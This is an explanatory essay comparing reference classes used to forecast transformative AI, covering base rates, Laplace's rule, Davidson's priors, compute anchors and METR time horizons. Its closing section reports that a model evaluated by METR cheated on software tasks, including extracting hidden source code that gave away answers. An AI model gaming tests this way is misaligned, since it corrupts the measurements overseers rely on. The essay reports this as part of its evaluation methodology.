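# Reference classes proposed for transformative AI and what each implies

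## What a reference class is and which question it can answer

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster takes to resemble the one at hand. Forecasters count how often such cases have occurred to get a starting estimate for something that has never happened. They have compared the arrival of very capable AI with earlier inventions, the industrial revolution, the spread of humans among other animals, nuclear weapons, and failed predictions of doom.

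To judge how likely a driver is to crash, a car insurer looks at other drivers in the same city and, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, can narrow the group by age or type of car. The share of those drivers who crashed in a year is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. A forecast made this way takes the outside view, which relies on similar past cases and leaves aside the details of the present one, such as this driver's eyesight. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a survey of reference classes for AI risk, gives the usual reasons for taking the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that it is much more likely to be realistic than a forecast based on the details of the case, if people apply both methods with equal skill. Philip Tetlock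 and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these reasons apply to human extinction by AI, which they consider too unlike anything in the past.

The forecaster has to choose the class, and several usually fit. Tetlock's example is Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the eurozone, so the case looked unique, but a forecaster could group it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. There is no reason to expect these classes to have the same base rate.

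The outcome needs a definition too. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. With a threshold of 10 percent of the population, the rate drops to 0.2 percent a year.

### What "transformative" means

Forecasts about AI mostly concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because it is defined by its consequences rather than by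 its abilities and price, it might come from systems that fall well short of human ability in some respects.

People also use "transformative" for much smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) collected four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Another includes any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, an enormous range.

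They address this by separating three levels. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how large it is.

- **Narrowly transformative AI** changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative AI**, in their weaker sense of the term, reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies: most of the economy comes to use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions.
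- **Radically transformative AI** shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

The choice of level determines which past cases belong in the class, and therefore the base rate. Drawing on Robert Ayres and other writers on technological change, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list five technological transformations since 1770, from coal and steam to computers and telecommunications. That is about one every fifty years. The radical level has two members in the roughly ten thousand years since farming began, or one every five thousand years. These counts are very crude, because each starts at its own first event and Ayres treats the first two of the five transformations as the industrial revolution itself, but the choice of level still changes the rate by a factor of a hundred.

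Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also see no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced change at the radical level alone. Clusters of technologies did, together with other social factors. A forecaster who counts individual inventions therefore has no successes to record, unless AI itself counts as a cluster. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it might, since the same underlying methods lead to language processing, computer vision and robotics.

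Economists have since tried to define the term more precisely, but their definitions differ. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) call AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, to at least three to five times its historical average. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens a conference volume, instead describes transformative AI by its capabilities, as millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic,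 models three scenarios for 2030 and uses "transformative" for the effects of the extreme one, in which GDP grows by 15 percent a year. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth, but a forecaster who accepted it could still say that AI was transforming business in the everyday sense of the word.

### Four questions

Even with the terms fixed, "how likely is transformative AI?" runs together several questions that call for different records:

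1. When will AGI arrive?
2. How much will the economy change?
3. Will a catastrophe follow, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control?
4. Will states go to war over it?

Karnofsky does some of this sorting in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he separates versions of the common reaction that forecasts of transformative AI are too wild to believe. One version is that people have tried to build such systems for decades and failed, which bears on the date. Another is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which bears on the size of the economic change. A third is that enthusiasts have overhyped AI before, which bears on how far to trust the forecasters. Answering one of these objections doesn't answer the others. Similarly, the fate of the mammoths after humans arrived may tell us something about catastrophe, but not about when AGI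 will come.

The classes that forecasters have proposed sort as follows.

| Reference class | What the record contains | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technical goals | How long scientific fields worked before reaching goals they had set themselves | When AGI arrives |
| The pace of computing | Growth in available computing power, set against an estimate of what AGI needs | When AGI arrives |
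| Technologies that underdelivered | Promises made for a technology and what came of them | When AGI arrives and how much the economy changes, as a correction to other forecasts |
| General-purpose technologies | Productivity after steam, electricity and computers | How much the economy changes |
| Past changes in the growth rate | The shifts to farming and then to industry | How much the economy changes, and roughly when |
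| Arrival of more capable species | Extinctions and lost resources among the species already there | Whether catastrophe follows |
| Feared inventions | Inventions that seemed to threaten humanity, and their outcomes | Whether catastrophe follows |
| Failed doomsday claims | Predictions of the end of the world | Whether catastrophe follows, as a check on warnings |
| Nuclear weapons | Decades of living with the weapons | Whether catastrophe follows, and whether states go to war |
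| Shifts in power between states | Cases of one state gaining on another, with or without a war | Whether states go to war |

The third question has to be divided further. Freitas-Groff tracks two outcomes: human extinction, and "takeover", by which he means the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI ends up controlling. The record of species provides evidence about both. He also considers governments and corporations, on the theory that an organised group is in some sense a superintelligence compared with one person, but their record only provides evidence about shares of resources. He also uses product defects, such as car recalls and withdrawn drugs. These give a frequency of malfunction, and someone then has to judge which malfunctions would count as catastrophes. An average across such classes therefore combines different kinds of quantities.

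### Estimating from a record without successes

For several of these questions, the record contains few or no successes. Plain counting divides successes by trials, so a record without successes gives a rate of zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. But plain counting gives the same zero after three trials as after three thousand. Extinction poses a further problem, because no human record could ever contain a case of it.

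Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the mirror image of this problem. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on every one of N days. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? Plain counting says 100 percent, even if N is three. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any evidence every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Updating that assumption on s successes in n trials gives the chance that the next trial succeeds:

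(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. It amounts to plain counting after adding two imaginary trials to the record, a success and a failure. The Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption, adds half a success and half a failure, which gives:

(s + 1/2) / (n + 1)

This prior puts more weight than Laplace's on chances close to 0 or 1, on the view that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It also gives its imaginary trials less weight, so real evidence outweighs them sooner.

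Davidson applies Laplace's rule to AGI. He starts counting in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and treats each calendar year as a trial. By 2020 that made 64 trials and no success. The probability of AGI in the following year is then zero by plain counting, 1/66 (about 1.5 percent) by Laplace's rule, and 0.5/65, or 1/130 (about 0.8 percent), with the Jeffreys prior. Five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, only lower the last two estimates to 1/71 and 1/140.

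The same rule covers longer periods. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82, which cancels to 65/82, or about 0.8. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. With the Jeffreys prior, Davidson gets 11 percent.

Before the first trial, both formulas give a probability of 1/2. For AGI, with one trial per year, this means an even chance of success in the first year of work, which Davidson finds implausibly high and replaces with a much lower figure. The length of a trial also matters a great deal at the start. Laplace's rule gives a 91 percent chance of success within the first ten years if a trial is a year, and 99 percent if it is a month. Trial length barely matters after a long run of failures. After 64 years without success, the rule gives a 1.52 percent chance for the next year using yearly trials and 1.54 percent using monthly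 ones.

The forecaster still has to decide what belongs on the list. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a feared invention wipes out humanity, and lists ten such inventions, none of which did. The Jeffreys prior gives 1/22, or 4.5 percent. With a list of a hundred, it gives 1/202, or 0.5 percent. Switching from Jeffreys to Laplace can at most double the answer, while lengthening the list from ten to a hundred cuts it to about a ninth. Freitas-Groff, who uses the Jeffreys prior for this class, concedes that his extinction figures depend heavily on the prior and that the definition of a threatening invention is subjective. The arithmetic suggests that the definition is a bigger problem than the prior.

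### Risk per year, risk per event and conditional probability

A base rate can come in different units, and forecasters often quote the number without them.

A yearly risk accumulates over time. If the yearly risk r stays the same, the chance of at least one occurrence in t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. At the rate of 2 percent a year for events that kill 1 percent of humanity, the chance of at least one such event is 18 percent over ten years and 64 percent over fifty.

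A risk per event is the chance that a single occurrence leads to the outcome. The chance that a given asteroid strike ends humanity, for example, is much larger than the chance that an asteroid ends humanity in a given year. For his class of known extinction threats, which includes asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, Freitas-Groff reports a weighted average risk of about 0.005 percent over fifty years and about 0.12 percent per occurrence. The second figure is more than twenty times the first, presumably because most fifty-year periods contain no large asteroid strike or nearby supernova.

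The conditional probability of catastrophe is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI, while the overall probability by some date also allows for AGI not arriving by then. Classes such as new species and feared inventions help estimate the conditional probability, since they record what happened after the species or invention arrived. To get the overall probability, a forecaster multiplies by the probability that AGI arrives by that date. Karnofsky, for example, puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three. If it comes, he sees at least a 50 percent chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of at least about one in three. Two people with the same view could therefore appear to disagree if one quoted the 50 percent figure and the other the 33 percent figure.

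Even someone who has drawn the distinction can easily make this mistake. Freitas-Groff's method estimates what superhuman AI would do in the fifty years after it appears, but his summary presents the resulting figures as the risk of extinction "by 2070", a period that starts about now. The two periods match only if superhuman AI already exists.

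## Estimating when AGI arrives from other ambitious technical goals

To get a starting estimate of when AGI will arrive, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard each year only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI research and whether anyone had built AGI. The estimate is what this person should have believed in 2021. A forecaster can then adjust it for everything the person missed.

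The simplest version counts only the years of failure, of which there were 64 by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036 worked out earlier. Davidson rejects that figure because the rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and someone in 1956 could have known that without knowing anything about AI. The early optimism also inflates later estimates, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the record of failure so far. Davidson compares this to estimating that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about another month, when most buildings last far longer.

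### How the method works

Davidson generalises Laplace's rule so that a forecaster can choose the year when counting starts, what counts as a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. That speed depends on the number of "virtual successes", the imaginary successes added to the record before counting starts. Laplace's rule uses one and the Jeffreys prior uses half of one.

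If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. A smaller v makes each failure lower the probability more. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 with v = 1 and to 1/600 with v = 0.1. Davidson finds the second drop much too large, since fifty failures in a row wouldn't be very surprising at odds of 1/100. With v = 10, a hundred failures lower the chance only to 1/110, which he finds much too small a drop. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

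With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. A forecaster who picks 1/300 therefore implies that, as of 1956, there was an even chance that AGI would take more than 299 years.

Davidson's central choice is 1/300, with yearly trials starting in 1956. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2 percent. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

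m / (N + n + m − 1)

Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, but that figure is his result for 2036. Using 4 percent as the first-trial probability in his formula would give about 15 percent for 2036.

The starting year matters surprisingly little. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 1945, the year of the first digital computer, gives a 4.1 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and starting in 2000 gives 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, gives 0.2 percent, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year now. Davidson therefore tries weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139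 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rises to about 3 percent.

He also tries defining a trial by growth in researcher-years or in computing power, which raises the estimates.

### The four classes

The estimate now depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson uses reference classes to set. He chose four that he could quantify, and says they aren't necessarily the most relevant. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula above to each of his figures.

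| Class | First-trial probability | How far Davidson trusts it | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious scientific fields | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative | Above 0.5%; 4.2% or 12% |
| Technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative | Below 8.9%, perhaps below 4.2% |
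| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative | 6.4% |

The class Davidson trusts most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. AGI seems to belong in it. The founders of AI research set out to build machines with every feature of intelligence, many experts think AGI is possible within decades, and Davidson cites a count of forty organisations working on it. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists eleven past successes in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, transport, communication and energy, which took a median of 75 years and a mean of 78.

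If AGI took about as long as these goals did, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson uses 1/50 as his optimistic estimate and 1/300 as his conservative one. He goes below 1/100 for several reasons. AGI may be harder than anything on the list, and it may require several breakthroughs and thousands of separate systems, each for a narrow task. A field may also progress more when its researchers explore freely than when they pursue a goal fixed in advance. Finally, he chose the examples because they had succeeded, and he cuts the estimate by a factor of three for this alone. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first hundred years, which he says "feels roughly right" for a conservative view.

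The technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 serve as a check on the first class. If pursuit by a serious field gives AGI a decent chance, it should do the same for other goals, and the method could predict too many world-changing inventions. One reader made a similar point in a comment on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced Davidson's report, and suggested that the same prior should work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or accurate forecasts ten years ahead. Davidson supposes that fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies and that the expected number to arrive within ten years is below 0.5, which gives a first-trial probability below 1/100. If the expected number is below 0.25, the limit is 1/300. These numbers are consistent if the fields have been failing for about a century. Ten fields over ten years make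 a hundred trials, so 0.5 expected successes means each field currently has a 1/200 chance per year, which is what a first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to after a hundred years of failure. Davidson gives very little weight to the precise figures.

The class of transformative developments gives another upper limit, because if AGI would be transformative, it can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. Davidson assumes that there have been two such developments and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an annual probability of 1/130. Simply counting developments since the start of farming gives only one every five thousand years, so most of the estimate comes from weighting by technological progress. Davidson finds the class somewhat informative because people often object that AGI's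 effects would be too large to be realistic, and the class lets him put a number on that objection. But he admits that there may be no past development comparable to AGI.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures, not selected for difficulty, stayed open. An open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. These are the best data of the four, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

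He combines the classes by judgement and arrives at a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, or a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The rough agreement among the four classes supports his range less than it appears to, because two of them only give upper limits and he trusts the conjectures least.

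### Repeating the sum at the end of 2026

If nobody has built AGI in Davidson's sense by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then would be 1 − 369/379, or 2.6 percent, down from 4.2 percent at the end of 2020.

Nearly all of this drop comes from the closer deadline. The chance for the next year has fallen only slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370. A new sixteen-year forecast, running to the end of 2042, would give 4.16 percent, compared with 4.22 percent for the original.

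The calculation ignores progress in AI, so the estimate for 2036 falls during six years in which AI systems improved enormously. The hermit hears once a year that AGI hasn't arrived, and that news can only lower the estimate. In 2021, Davidson thought that ignoring the state of AI made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were then nowhere near AGI. He therefore let the forecaster assume failure up to some later date. His overall central estimate, which also counts researcher-years and computing power, falls from 8.0 to 4.6 percent if there is no AGI by 2025. Ignoring progress probably makes the figure for 2036 too low now.

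The calculation is more useful for judging the popular argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried to build it for decades and failed. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/1064. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1 percent, as of the end of 2020, a forecaster needs a first-trial probability of about 1/1500. That forecaster would have thought in 1956 that AGI was more likely than not to be over 1,500 years away. The failures do count against high estimates, because with one virtual success they limit the chance of AGI by 2036 to at most about 20 percent, however easy AGI seemed in 1956.

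Karnofsky similarly concludes from the report that it shouldn't be too surprising if transformative AI arrives soon, because the history of AI is short and investment is rising quickly. He quotes Davidson's overall estimates of 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100 as forecasts of transformative AI, though Davidson's estimates are for AGI.

### Whether every year has the same chance

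The formula unrealistically assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too much other work had to come first. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, calls it "obvious nonsense" that a failed year leaves researchers exactly where they were. Another points out that many models of innovation give each paper or patent a similar chance of success, though success in those models can be as modest as a citation.

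This also came up in the academic reviews of the full report, which were written by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Davidson published responses, and discusses the constant chance at greatest length in the one to Hájek and Strasser. He gives three answers in the report itself. First, a forecaster can start counting later, once success has become possible. Second, the forecaster can model AGI as several tasks, each with its own chance of success, which makes early success very unlikely. Davidson tried this and found that after twenty to fifty years the results came within a factor of two of the simple model's. Third, he argues that the shape of the model hardly matters, because the results depend mainly on how hard AGI looked at the start and how strongly failures should count.

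The answer about several tasks holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many tasks are left, because after some decades there might be just one. Another of Davidson's calculations gives a very different result for someone who thinks that several separate problems remain. He assigns each unsolved problem Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and 64 years of failure. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20 percent with one problem left, 4 percent with two, and 0.8 percent with three. With three problems, the chance by 2120 is still 22 percent. The calculation assumes that progress on one problem is no sign of progress on the others, which Davidson considers aggressive. Still, a modest belief about what remains to be done can matter more than the choice between his four classes.

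Hájek and Strasser also connected the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If a project closely resembles one class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster can be confident about its difficulty and should use more virtual successes. AGI loosely resembles several classes that differ a lot, which favours using fewer. But using half a virtual success instead of one only lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

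### Adding the goals that fields haven't reached

Several entries in Davidson's list of successes measure how long an invention took to spread rather than how long a field took to reach a goal, which is a more basic problem than selection. The computing entry in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* runs from the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945 to 2015, when more than three billion people used the internet, which nobody in 1945 was aiming for. The steam entry starts in 1712, with a commercial engine already on sale, and ends in 1860, when steam supplied 80 percent of power in the United States. The entries for solar panels and electrification have the same problem. Removing these four entries only lowers the median from 75 to 69 years, so the mismatch has little effect on the estimate.

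The selection of examples could change the estimate much more. Fusion power is a good test because it meets every condition that Davidson uses to put AGI in this class. Physicists have explicitly pursued it since about 1950 with serious funding, and experts think it is feasible. Davidson cites the human brain as proof that general intelligence can exist, and the sun provides similar proof for fusion. Yet after some 75 years, no fusion plant supplies a power grid.

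A crude way to include unfinished goals is to divide successes by total years of effort, since an unfinished goal adds years but no success. Davidson's eleven successes took about 860 years, or one success per 78 years. Adding fusion barely changes the rate, to one per 85. Lowering it to Davidson's conservative estimate of 1/300 per year would require about 33 unfinished goals as old as fusion, or three for every success. That estimate therefore amounts to a guess that ambitious fields fail, or haven't succeeded yet, about three times as often as they succeed.

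Davidson proposes, as future research, listing goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI and seeing how often the fields reached them. The list could include cures for most cancers and a theory uniting gravity with quantum mechanics. Whoever compiles it has to decide how serious an effort must be to count, and whether a field that achieved half its aim has failed. Davidson would also like to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be a big deal.

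He has a partial defence against the charge of selection. A year counts as a trial only if a serious field is making a sustained effort, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long effort is a sign of promise. Fusion weakens this defence somewhat, since researchers there have worked for 75 years without building a power plant.

Fusion also shows how little information the class gives about any particular technology. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 75 failures, the chance of fusion power within ten years is 2.6 percent, the same as for AGI. Anyone who thinks one is much closer than the other must be relying on what current machines can do.

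### Whether Apollo is a better comparison

The moon landing is the end point of Davidson's entry for flight, which starts in 1900 and so lasts 69 years. But President Kennedy only set the goal in 1961, which makes Apollo an eight-year project. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested yet another class, "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", that includes flying to the moon along with immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. There the same landing took thousands of years. (They also suggested hard business problems, the gap between an invention's conception and its realisation, the automation of jobs, and growth of the world economy. Davidson replies that he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would give.)

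The case for using Apollo is that money and urgency might matter more than how long ago someone first had the idea. A reference class of crash programmes, usually Apollo and the Manhattan Project, would imply much earlier dates for AGI. If the median time to success is eight years, the first-trial probability is 1/9.

A first-trial probability of 1/10, counting from 1956 with 70 failures by the end of 2026, gives an 11 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But AI research in 1956 was a summer meeting and a handful of researchers, a far smaller effort than Apollo. The 1/10 figure also makes past failures strangely strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Davidson calculates that someone who started with that figure and a 20 percent probability that AGI is impossible would have raised the latter to 67 percent by 2020. He takes such results as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below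 1/20.

A forecaster can avoid this by starting the count when the crash programme began. If it began at the end of 2020, for example, there are six failures by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 42 percent. Although the starting year hardly mattered with a first-trial probability of 1/300, here it changes the answer by a factor of almost four, and nobody announced a start date for AGI as Kennedy did for the moon programme.

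Crash programmes are an even more selective group than Davidson's successes, because governments tend to pay for them when the remaining work looks like engineering. By the time Kennedy spoke, the Soviet Union had put a man in orbit, and the physics of reaching the moon was well understood. Money didn't produce the same result where the science was missing. The United States began a large funded campaign against cancer in 1971 and still hasn't eliminated the disease. Apollo is therefore a good comparison for AGI only if researchers already know roughly how to build AGI. They may, but a forecaster would have to look at the AI systems themselves to find out.

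## Estimating when AGI arrives from the pace of computing

Davidson's hermit knows how much effort has gone into AI research but not how capable AI systems have become. Other forecasters have tried to measure how far along AI is. They take something that has grown steadily, such as the computing power a dollar buys, decide what level of it would amount to human ability, and work out when the trend will get there. If the quantity now stands at C, the target is T and each doubling takes d months, the wait in months is

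d × log₂(T / C)

The reference class consists of the past doublings, and the forecaster assumes that the next ones will be like them.

The faster computing grows, the less a mistake about the computing target shifts the forecast. Setting the target a thousand times too low leaves out about ten doublings. That makes the forecast fifteen years early if computing doubles every eighteen months, but a little over three years early if it doubles every four months. This helps only if reaching the target would bring AGI.

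Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares this kind of forecast to watching a thermometer in a pan of water. There are no bubbles at 150°F, but anyone who knows water boils at 212°F can predict them. With AI, nobody knows the boiling point, and it isn't obvious what to measure. A trend in how impressive AI systems are would be ideal, but Karnofsky doubts experts could agree on one. Computers played superhuman chess by 1997, long before they could reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs, and he has often seen one AI researcher call a result huge and another call it minor. He would rather project underlying quantities such as the size and cost of AI models.

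### Comparing computers with the brain

The older forecasts of this kind used the human brain's computing power as their target. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole of human behaviour would take 100 trillion instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. His earlier estimate, in *Mind Children* (1988), was 10 trillion.

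The hardware arrived roughly when predicted. By 2025, a graphics card costing about $2,000 could do roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, but that hardware alone isn't enough to produce AGI.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a higher target in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 20 quadrillion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019, but a graphics card at about that price in 2019 was more than a thousand times too slow. The fastest supercomputers had passed his target by 2013, and nobody could make them think like people. Kurzweil allowed ten more years for software and predicted human-level AI by 2029, a date he has kept to. That date could turn out roughly right even though his price forecast was badly wrong, which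 suggests that the price of brain-sized hardware was not a very good guide to it.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead linked computing to ability through training, because modern AI systems acquire their abilities that way. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it. Her anchors ranged from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations, to all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41. Several estimates for training a neural network comparable to the brain fell between these. She then projected cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and greater spending, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

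The highest anchor is 56 doublings above the lowest, so the predicted date depends heavily on how a forecaster weights them. Cotra gave little weight to the lowest, the computation in a human childhood. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is some twenty times the lowest anchor, and GPT-4 was not transformative, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15 to 35 percent. Her biological estimates hadn't changed, but she had settled on a somewhat lower bar for what counts as transformative and found it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough.

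### Counting trials by researchers and computing power

Davidson includes computing in his estimate without setting a target amount for AGI. He keeps his formula but counts a trial each time an input to AI research grows by a fixed percentage, instead of each year. If the percentage is 1, a tenfold increase in computing power counts as 231 trials, whether it takes two years or thirty. He tries this with the total researcher-years spent on AI and with the computing power used to develop the largest systems. This considerably raises his estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036.

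| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimates rise because Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly until 2036, so many trials would occur within a few years. To reach his overall estimate of 8 percent, he puts 30 percent of the weight on each way of counting and 10 percent on AGI being impossible, then adjusts these weights for the failures so far. A more pessimistic version puts no weight on computing power and 20 percent on impossibility, and gives 1 percent by 2036. His optimistic version gives 18 percent. He chose all the starting weights by intuition.

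When growth is fast, the trials also happen sooner. Five years without AGI, through the end of 2025, lower the calendar-year estimate for 2036 by about a third but the overall estimate by more than 40 percent, probably because so much of the expected growth in inputs came early. A forecaster who repeats the calculation now should therefore replace Davidson's 2021 projection of computing power with actual growth since then. Unexpectedly heavy spending since 2021 would mean more failed trials, though it might also justify a higher projection of future growth.

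### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, projects trends in what AI systems can do rather than in inputs such as computing power. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. Karnofsky had imagined a similar progression, in which AI might first do anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten. He thought this progression could be confusing to forecast from.

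METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed, and for the rest it relies on estimates. It then runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the system's time horizon is h, the fitted chance of success is

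1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the system works, and AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon results for several AI models. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

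If a forecaster sets the target at a working month of 167 hours, the time horizon must double 3.8 times from 12 hours. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, that would take about 27 months, until spring 2028. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months. If that is rounded to four months, the wait is about 15 months, until spring 2027.

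The starting point is very uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. AI would have reached a horizon of one working month in July 2026 if it started from 66 hours and doubled every four months, but would reach it in January 2029 if it started from 5 hours and doubled every seven. The date also depends on the success rate chosen. The 80 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours in early 2026, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month, or nearly two years at four months per doubling.

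### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

METR can estimate a system's time horizon only if the system completes some tasks and fails others. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A few successes or failures on those five can change the estimate substantially.

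Cheating makes time-horizon estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. The gap is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, and METR doesn't regard any of these values as reliable.

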